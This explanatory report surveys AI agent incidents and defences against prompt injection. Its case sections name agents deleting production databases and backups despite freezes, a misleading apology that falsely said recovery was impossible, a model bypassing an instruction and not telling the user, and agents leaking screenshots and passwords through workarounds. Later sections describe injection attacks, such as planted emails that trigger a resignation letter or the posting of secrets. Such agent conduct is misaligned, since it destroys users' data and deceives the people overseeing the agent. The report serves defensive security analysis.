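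Agent platforms store other credentials too. In October 2026, an intruder entered an old system that OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, was shutting down. The intruder may have obtained customers' keys for AI services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, the incident affected 1.4% of users of Console, OpenCode's service for sharing model access within a team. The keys give access to accounts with AI providers, so the most obvious risk is unauthorised use at the customer's expense. They do not give a thief the direct access to client records that the Drift tokens did.

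### Replit: a deletion without an attacker

Replit sells a platform on which an AI agent writes and runs software from a user's description. On 18 July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, posted that the agent had deleted his live database while he was testing the platform. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

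A "code and action freeze" was meant to prevent any changes to the live system, but it was not technically enforced, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced an apology for running unauthorised commands and "panicking" when its queries returned nothing.

This confession is poor evidence of what went wrong. A model generates an explanation of its earlier actions as it generates any other text, and the explanation can be false. The agent was wrong on at least one important point when it claimed that Lemkin could not restore the data with Replit's rollback function. He recovered the data himself, and according to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, a rollback includes database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

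Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development databases, which programmers use for testing, from production databases, which hold live data. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything. NDTV reports that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into the cause.

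Separating the databases is the most important of these changes, because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. If the agent makes the same mistake in a test database, the company loses only test data. But an agent that puts finished software into production still needs some access to the live system.

### Deletions and disclosures in 2026

In April 2026, another coding agent erased the production database of the company PocketOS. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent deleted the storage volume after running into an obstacle, and the deletion took nine seconds. The backups were also deleted, according to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report. That is worse than the Replit case, since a backup that the agent can delete offers no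 protection against the agent. The same report mentions an internal agent at Amazon's cloud division that disabled part of a working system, leaving a service down for about 13 hours. It also quotes Sergei Zhitinsky, founder of the company Git in Sky, who points out that a ban stated only in a conversation with the model places no technical limit on it.

The cause of a Swedish incident in October is less clear. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent with access to the production company's server had deleted the finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Both explanations could be true if a person gave the agent too much access, but TV4 has not released the details. The accounts agree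 that the backup failed. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the raw footage survived and that the broadcaster moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

Agents can also publish data by mistake, and the largest known case came to light on 30 September 2026. Corvin (2026) reports in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* that the security company Glow found more than 13,000 private screenshots from 343 firms that coding agents had made public. Some of the screenshots in the leak, which Glow called PixelLeak, showed customer records or unreleased features.

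The agents had been trying to attach screenshots to proposed code changes, as programmers often do so that colleagues can see a change's effect. On GitHub, where many companies store their code, a person can attach an image through the website, but the command-line tools that agents use could not do this for private repositories. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* explains that the agents left the code in the private repository and put the images in a public one, where reviewers could load them. The images appeared correctly, so the developers had no reason to suspect a problem.

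In 93% of cases the public repository was under the developer's personal username, not the company's account, so a company that checked only its own account would have missed it. In about a third of the affected firms, developers used a tool called gitshot that attached screenshots in this way. At one firm, without any attacker or stolen credential, agents turned the workaround into a reusable set of instructions, and many agents began applying it to every development task.

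*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026), an account from a security vendor, describes a coding assistant that sent live company passwords to an outside AI service in ten sessions. The assistant could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables, settings in which programs often keep passwords. When a model runs on another company's servers, everything the agent reads into its context goes there too, a leak that companies easily overlook.

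An agent can cause a leak without having access to the data itself. In March 2026, a Meta employee acted on technical advice that an agent had posted in an internal forum without permission. The change exposed large amounts of company and user data for more than two hours to engineers who were not authorized to see it, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that "no user data was mishandled". Reducing the agent's permissions would not have prevented the exposure, because the employee made the change using their own.

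### Why public cases cannot give a rate

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the data security company Cyera identified 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. According to RIAMO, Cyera examined 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. It recorded actual damage in 137 cases, including 65 in which agents deleted data. The agents almost always had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands.

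These figures show how agents fail, but they can't be used to calculate how often, because there is no public count of the agents in use, or of the tasks they completed, for companies as a whole. Sixty-five deletions could therefore be a high rate or a low one.

The count of failures is also incomplete. A company that restores a database from a backup has little reason to announce it, and the developers in the PixelLeak case did not know that anything had gone wrong. Journalists and security vendors, however, have good reason to publicise the most dramatic cases. The total also depends on the unit used, since the Drift theft is one incident, or more than 700 if each potentially affected organisation is counted separately.

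Incident databases can introduce errors. The OECD's incident monitor publishes AI-generated summaries, and its entry *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) treats the Varonis demonstration as actual theft. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes Lemkin's loss as permanent, although he recovered the data. Reports can also misidentify an agent's maker. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, says that Anthropic operates Cursor, the coding tool in the April deletion, but Cursor is a separate company's product.

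The data security company Cyberhaven found that agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated publishing tasks, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). The researchers chose the tasks, which may be much harder or easier than normal work. In a SailPoint survey cited by ITPro, 39% of respondents said agents had accessed systems without authorisation. This suggests that the problem is common, but a company with one such episode counts the same as a company with hundreds.

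### The cases by entry route

Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, which have no known victims. The Drift theft was a criminal attack. Nobody attacked the agent in the remaining cases, though the cause of the Swedish deletion is still disputed.

| Case | Entry route | Authority held | Control that would have stopped or reduced the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 (demonstration) | Email that Copilot retrieved | Reading whatever the employee could open | Keeping outside email apart from confidential files; blocking automatic web requests |
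| SearchLeak, 2026 (demonstration) | Instruction in a link the employee clicked | Reading whatever the employee could open | Requiring the user to confirm a search that arrives in a link |
| ReLeak, 2026 (demonstration) | Email that Copilot retrieved | Reading the employee's data, creating files and running code | Blocking outgoing requests from every service that handles Copilot's output |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 (attack) | Stolen access tokens | Reading customers' Salesforce records and some mailboxes | Short-lived tokens that work only from Drift's own systems; narrower scopes |
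| Replit, 2025 (agent error) | Agent's own command | Deleting a production database | Separate development and production databases |
| PocketOS, 2026 (agent error) | Agent's own command | Deleting production data and backups | Human approval for deletions; backups beyond the agent's reach |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, 2026 (disputed) | Deletion on a production server | Reportedly, access to the finished edit | A working, separate backup |
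| PixelLeak, 2026 (agent error) | Agent's workaround for a missing feature | Creating public repositories from developers' accounts | Blocking uploads to public repositories |
| Coding assistant, 2026 (agent error) | Agent's search for a missing file | Reading every password in the computer's settings | Keeping passwords where the agent cannot read them |
| Meta, 2026 (bad advice) | Employee who followed the agent's advice | The employee's own permissions | A second person's review before any change to data access |

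## Making the model resist hostile instructions

EchoLeak exploited several gaps in Microsoft's software, including in its link and image filters, but the attack could begin only because Copilot's model followed instructions in a stranger's email. The large AI laboratories therefore train their models to ignore hostile instructions and add filters to catch what the models miss. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, that it wants people to trust an agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

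The best argument for this approach is that one developer can protect every deployer at once. When OpenAI discovered a new class of attacks on Atlas, it trained a new version of the agent's model and gave it to all Atlas users. A small retailer with no security staff gets the same protection as a bank. The agent can also keep doing work that a strict permission rule might forbid.

A well-trained model may also handle situations that no rule foresaw, such as the missing GitHub feature that led to PixelLeak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides some evidence for this. A system card is a developer's published report on the capabilities, tests and safeguards of a model or agent. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an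 unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases, and its successor Astra did so in 3.4%. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately hard, so the figures are not error rates for normal work.

A model that can use judgement can also reason its way around a rule. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a near-final version of the model that fetched a web page with a command-line tool despite clear instructions not to. The model had convinced itself that the rule did not apply, and it did not tell the user what it had done.

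### Training and filtering

Developers train models to prioritize instructions by their source, an ordering that OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. The developer's and deployer's rules come first and the user's requests second. Text that the agent finds in an email or on a web page should not be able to redirect it.

This ordering is hard to apply to the fictional retailer's support agent, whose job is to act on emailed requests from outsiders. The agent has to follow some instructions in emails to be useful, so it may carry out a reasonable request that comes from an impostor.

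The model also has to distinguish text by its source. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed, marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on that request. A deployer can add both with little effort and without retraining the model.

Adversarial training changes the model itself. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train a language model as an automated attacker. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises its draft and tries again several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked.

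OpenAI expects its own attacker to find many weaknesses before criminals do, because outsiders cannot see the Atlas agent's reasoning. In one example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a letter of resignation on the user's behalf. OpenAI used this attack to harden Atlas. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other.

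Classifiers work outside the main model. Anthropic uses classifiers it calls probes to inspect the result of each tool call before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In some products it adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both.

### Attack rates in 2026

Much of the published testing depends on one security firm, Gray Swan, which was founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. It runs public contests in red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Gray Swan turns successful attacks into a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish results on it. The attacks are designed to make an agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money.

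In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker with results for many developers' models. It says it funds these public tests itself and controls the findings, although it also does private testing for AI laboratories. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, but does not seem to have given Nvidia favourable treatment. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst prompt-injection result, at 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

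The table gives results for recent models from three developers. The Claude figures are for the model with extended thinking, meaning it reasons at length before acting.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,130 attacks, no added filters | 15 | 2.0% | Anthropic, July |
| Claude Opus 5 | Automated attacker, coding | 200 per scenario | 13 of 40 scenarios; 4 with probes | Anthropic, July |
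| Claude Opus 5 | Automated attacker, operating software through the screen | 200 per scenario | 1 of 14 scenarios, with or without probes | Anthropic, July |
| Claude Opus 5 | Professional red-teamers' attacks, web browsing | 10 per scenario | 11 of 129 scenarios; none with both filters | Anthropic, July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks, safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI, September |
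| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica, December |

The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra are not directly comparable because OpenAI's set included attacks from a later contest, and those attacks may be harder. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on OpenAI's set (27.0%) than in Anthropic's test (20.0%). Opus 5 may well be more resistant than Astra, but these figures don't show by how much.

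Results also vary between settings. Attacks on Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in the coding test but in 29.7% in the browser test without added filters. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when it operated software through a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reported. Deployers therefore can't assume that a model that resists attacks while coding will resist them as well in a browser.

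With both filters, no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, the best result in the table. By a standard statistical rule, the true failure rate could still be about 2% of such scenarios. But filters can add a lot of protection, since Mythos 5 also went from 71 broken scenarios to none.

Training protects only deployers who choose a hardened model, so these figures weaken the claim that it protects every deployer at once. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives an attack success rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, far above Argon's. Companies can download some models and run them on their own servers, but they then also lose any filters the developer runs on its own service.

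### When the attacker adapts

A weak defence can look strong when it is tested only against known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The study used adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to each defence, and gave the attackers plenty of computing power. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

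The defenses that failed included every kind the laboratories use. Against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four detectors, three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%. Many of the successful attacks looked harmless out of context, so a stricter detector would also have blocked more legitimate messages.

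The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69% of them.

Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their criticism is more credible because their employers rely on these methods. But they gave attackers advantages that a criminal often lacks, such as a detector's confidence scores, and they mainly tested published research defences, not the models that laboratories released in 2026. Their results give good reason to distrust any low failure rate measured only against known attacks, but they don't imply that Opus 5 would fail 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

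Image-recognition models became more robust when developers generated new attacks throughout training instead of preparing a fixed set in advance, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's automated attacker follows a similar principle, so OpenAI's models may resist attacks better than the 2025 defences did.

Public contests offer another check, because participants can invent attacks that a laboratory did not expect. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large contest with cash prizes on Gray Swan's platform. In one successful attack, a participant got an AI assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. The contest led to a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming. Anthropic has since stopped using it because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

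People still kept finding new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time, and broke every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

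A success rate averaged over all attempts includes many clumsy ones. When Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with attacks it classed as "very strong", a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, about nine times the contest figure for the same model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. A rate in a system card therefore means little without a description of the attacks used.

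### Can training solve the problem?

David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre argues that detection, training and marking all try to impose a distinction between commands and content that the technology lacks. Better test scores don't answer this objection, because it concerns how models work. He advises companies to treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every precaution, and to be wary of sellers who claim their product can "stop" it. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be unsuitable.

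He fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Companies built databases into their websites before most had adequate defences, and leaks continued for about a decade before safer defaults became common.

OpenAI agrees with much of this. Its Atlas post describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams and social engineering, which people have never eliminated either. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* calls the problem far from solved, although the company hopes that agents will eventually handle high-value tasks without significant risk from it.

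OpenAI expects constant testing and retraining to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. David C accepts that such methods reduce the risk, but he wants designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. OpenAI also advises Atlas users to limit what the agent can do, by keeping it logged out of accounts it does not need, giving it narrow tasks and checking its requests for confirmation.

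### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, an attacker who keeps trying can have a high chance of succeeding at least once. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attack has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Only 69 attempts are needed for an even chance. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%. Sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing, so a tenfold reduction in the success rate may improve security less than it appears to.

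The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, however the others turned out. Real attempts are often related, because an agent may be vulnerable in one situation and hard to fool in another. Repeating an approach that doesn't work in a given situation gains the attacker little. A single strong attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, which would imply about 99% after 100 attempts under the formula, but Gray Swan measured 63%.

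Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 show how uneven the risk can be. When the model operated software through a screen, 0.54% of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes were in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. The average therefore greatly understated the risk in that scenario and overstated it in the other 13. Deployers usually can't tell whether their own system resembles that scenario or the others.

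Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so the formula understates the danger. Nasr and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be.

If thousands of companies use the same model, a hostile text that works against one company may work against many of them. Anthropic notes that an attacker can plant a single text on a public web page for any number of agents to read. The drawback of protecting every company through a shared model is that a weakness in it exposes them all. Differences between models limit the effect somewhat. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked against a Qwen model but not against any closed model (one whose developer keeps the underlying files private).

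The formula also gives a rough check on OpenAI's figures. When OpenAI tested Astra with its own automated attackers, the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections. If every attack had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, but Gray Swan's attacks reached 8.5%. Astra may have learned to resist OpenAI's attackers better than other people's, or Gray Swan may have selected harder attacks.

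### Falling rates and monitoring

Supporters of model training can point out that attack success rates keep falling when models are compared on the same test. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. In the browser test without added filters, the number of broken scenarios fell from 81 to 11. Astra's rate of 8.5% is less than a third of its predecessor's.

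Anthropic tuned the attacker in the coding test on older models and then used it on newer ones, which may account for some of the improvement. But the progress is probably real, because in the test where the model operated software through a screen, the number of broken scenarios fell from seven to one even though the attacker worked directly on the test cases.

Comparisons between tests are much less reliable. In 2025, Anthropic reported a browser attack rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without added safeguards. According to VentureBeat, the rate for Opus 4.8 in May 2026 was 31.5%. Anthropic had changed the test in between, so the higher rate does not show that the newer model was worse.

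Monitoring could also stop an attacker before the hundredth attempt. Anthropic argues that its tests make attacks easier than they are in reality, where attackers don't know the details of the target system and risk detection each time they try. David C similarly argues that an attacker will probably need to refine an attack, so a company that logs its agent's activity and investigates failed tool calls may notice the early attempts.

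This reply works against someone who sends 100 emails to the same support address, but an attacker can instead buy access to the same product or download an open model and practise where the target company sees nothing. Anthropic's coding test suggests that such practice can help, since an attacker tuned on older models still broke 13 of 40 scenarios on Opus 5. However, that attacker had practised on the same scenarios, which a real one usually could not do.

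An attacker can also send one email to each of 1,000 companies. Each company sees only one attempt, so it can't spot a pattern. The model's developer is more likely to spot it because it may see the same text arriving at many customers. OpenAI says it looks for attacks across its whole platform. A company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't get this help unless it shares its logs with someone.

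If the model reads a hostile instruction in an email and ignores it, the attempt may go unnoticed because there is no failed tool call to investigate. A filter on incoming text might flag the email, but an attacker can word it to get past the filter, as in EchoLeak.

The resistance a model needs depends on what an attacker gains from one success. If an agent only sorts incoming mail into folders, a 2% chance of a successful attack may be acceptable, because the company can move a misfiled message back. David C advises designers to assume that a successful attacker has direct access to the agent's tools, which at the fictional retailer means access to every customer's record. A more resistant model makes that outcome rarer but does not reduce the damage when it happens, whereas system designs such as CaMeL limit what an attacker's text can make an agent do.

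## Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools

Another approach assumes that an attacker will sometimes fool the model and limits what can happen next. Its central rule, set out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the system around it must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The researchers, from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they propose agents that can do less.

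The main advantage of this kind of limit is that if the software blocks a certain tool call, every attempt to make that call fails, however often an attacker tries. The limit also works against attacks nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on recognising them.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could control, and a way to communicate externally that could be used to steal the data. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, that agents in companies often have all three.

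The fictional retailer's support agent reads customer records, accepts email from anyone, and sends replies. To obey the rule, the retailer would have to remove one of these abilities. The agent can't do its job without outside email, and without customer records it could answer only general questions about opening hours or returns. The least disruptive change is to let it draft replies that an employee then sends.

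That would protect the records from theft but not from tampering. An outsider could still persuade the agent to replace the email address on someone's account, since this doesn't require the agent to send him anything.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) covers tampering as well. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: (1) processing untrustworthy input, (2) having access to sensitive systems or private data, and (3) changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. Under this rule, an employee would have to approve the support agent's account changes as well as its replies, which is much of the work the retailer wanted to save.

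A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's article, labels every combination of two properties "Safe". This label is too generous, because a company can be wrong about which properties its agent has. For instance, Copilot could not send email, but the EchoLeak attack still got data out of it.

The retailer also can't satisfy the rule by splitting the work between two sessions, one that reads the email and one that changes accounts, if the first passes a free-text note to the second, because the note could carry the attack. The security of the split depends on what the first session may pass to the second.

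### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to control how untrusted text reaches an agent's tools. In the most restrictive, the action-selector pattern, the model only matches a request to an action on a fixed list and never sees the result. For example, a customer might ask about an order in her own words and receive a link to it. Hostile text in the order record can't affect the model, but the model can't use the record to answer a question or choose a next step.

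In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it sees any of their results. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, although it can still change what the email says. The agent also can't change its plan when it finds something unexpected.

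When an agent has many documents to read, the map-reduce pattern gives each one to a separate model without tools and accepts only a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A second step collects the answers. A malicious document can cause its own misclassification but can't affect how the system treats the others. The pattern doesn't suit work that requires reading several documents together.

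The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, gives tools to a privileged model that never reads untrusted text and leaves that text to a quarantined model without tools. The quarantined model might extract an address from an email, which ordinary software then stores under a name such as VAR. The privileged model can issue a call to send a message to VAR, and the software fills in the real address when it makes the call. The privileged model can therefore pass the content along but can't react to it. In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes the whole task as a computer program, which allows longer plans under the same restriction.

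The context-minimisation pattern defends against hostile users. If someone asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to give a large discount, the system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply. This removes the instructions, along with anything else the customer mentioned that might have made the reply more helpful.

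Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to ten cases, including a furniture shop's support chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders. For this chatbot, they suggest action selection or context minimisation. They also recommend either requiring customers to present their own credentials before the chatbot acts or having the software restrict each session to one customer's data. No pattern covers every threat, so they advise combining several in an agent built for one purpose.

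### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute pattern. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced it. Schneier (2025) wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* that CaMeL seems like an important advance.

*ToolFence* (2026) describes CaMeL's parts. A privileged model turns the user's trusted request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from and what the program may do with it. When the program has to make sense of untrusted text, the interpreter sends it to a quarantined model, which returns a structured value. The interpreter checks each tool call against the policy of the retailer or other deployer before making it.

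CaMeL needs a trusted request to plan from, and a customer's email can't serve as one because anybody might have written it. Suppose, then, that one of the retailer's employees tells the agent to process the change of delivery address in the oldest unread message. The privileged model has seen only this instruction when it writes a program like this:

```
message  = read_mail("support", "oldest unread")
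address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the new delivery address", message.body)
customer = find_customer(message.sender)
change_delivery_address(customer, address)
send_mail(customer.email, "We have changed your delivery address.")
```

The interpreter runs the first line and marks the message as coming from outside. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the message and returns the sender's address, which the interpreter also marks as coming from outside. The third line retrieves the customer's record. Because the program used the sender's address to find that record, the interpreter also marks the choice of customer as dependent on the email.

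Before running the fourth line, the interpreter checks the policy. If the retailer's policy requires an employee to confirm any address taken from an email, the interpreter stops and shows her the customer, the new address and their source. If she agrees, the interpreter makes the change. The last line sends a fixed sentence to the email address already on file, and the policy might allow this without a further check.

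Suppose the message contains the white text from the earlier example, an instruction for the support system to replace the account's email address. The program has no step that does this, and the text can't add one. The text might affect the quarantined model's output, but at worst that model returns a false delivery address, which the employee then sees.

None of this works unless the interpreter is sound. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even a restricted Python keeps features, such as its handling of data types and errors, that make it hard to prove strong guarantees about where data flows. It recommends using a small language designed for security instead.

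### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

Researchers mostly test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and consumer software. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes its four environments: a workspace with email and files, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker's goals. Testers first measure how many tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks it. They then pair each task with each attacker's goal in the same environment, plant hostile text in the material the agent reads, and count how often the attacker succeeds.

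*AgentSys* (2026) tested several defences on AgentDojo, all with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Before the agent starts, the tool filter in the table uses a model to choose the tools the task needs, then switches off the rest.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.2% | 47.5% | 14.7% |
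| Tool filter | 61.5% | 50.7% | 8.3% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |

In the *AgentSys* test with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. That large loss is probably close to the worst case, because *AgentSys* promotes a competing design and GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model that may struggle to write a correct program for a whole task in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, describes CaMeL's drop in completed tasks on AgentDojo as comparatively modest.

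The tool filter seems to offer a better trade-off. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) cites AgentDojo results in which, with the larger GPT-4o, 6.5% of attacks got past the filter and the agent lost no usefulness. But a tool filter can't stop an attack that uses the same tools as the task. If the retailer's agent needs the account-change tool to serve a customer, the filter leaves that tool available to an attacker as well.

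### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a second design, FIDES. It uses information-flow control, an older technique in which software labels data and checks the labels before the data goes anywhere.

In FIDES, each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. Text derived from two documents may go only to people who may read both. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read the other, only B and C may read a summary of the two.

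FIDES then applies two main policies. It allows a consequential tool call only if the call and its contents derive from trusted data, and it lets data leave only if every recipient is on the list of readers. Deployers can relax the first policy for particular parts of a call, for example, to let an agent send an untrusted summary to a recipient whom the user named.

CaMeL's model plans the whole task in advance, while the model in FIDES chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can open the variable, but doing so makes the whole conversation untrusted, and FIDES then blocks consequential tool calls. The model can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the data. A yes-or-no answer carries a single bit, too little to hold a hostile instruction,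 so a deployer may decide to let the agent act on it.

On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent using GPT-4o. FIDES let 21 through with its policy checks switched off, because the model sometimes read the contents of a variable and followed the malicious instructions in it. No attacks succeeded with the checks on. That result mainly confirms that the software enforced its own rules, so the share of tasks that agents still completed under those rules is more informative.

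| Environment | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks | Tasks whose steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The undefended agent completed about 84% of tasks on average across the four environments, while FIDES completed 50%. Hiding data in variables helped, since an ordinary agent under the same checks completed only 42%. Some of the loss occurred because the model did not always use variables correctly. In the travel environment, FIDES's completion rate rose from 41% to 68% when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Newer models may reduce this part of the loss further.

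The guarantee also doesn't cover indirect leaks, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, might infer something about the confidential data that influenced those choices. Blocking this too would make the agent almost unusable.

### Early use in products

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A hidden instruction in a public report tells the agent to open a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. FIDES lets the agent open the file but labels the contents private and blocks the agent from posting them publicly.

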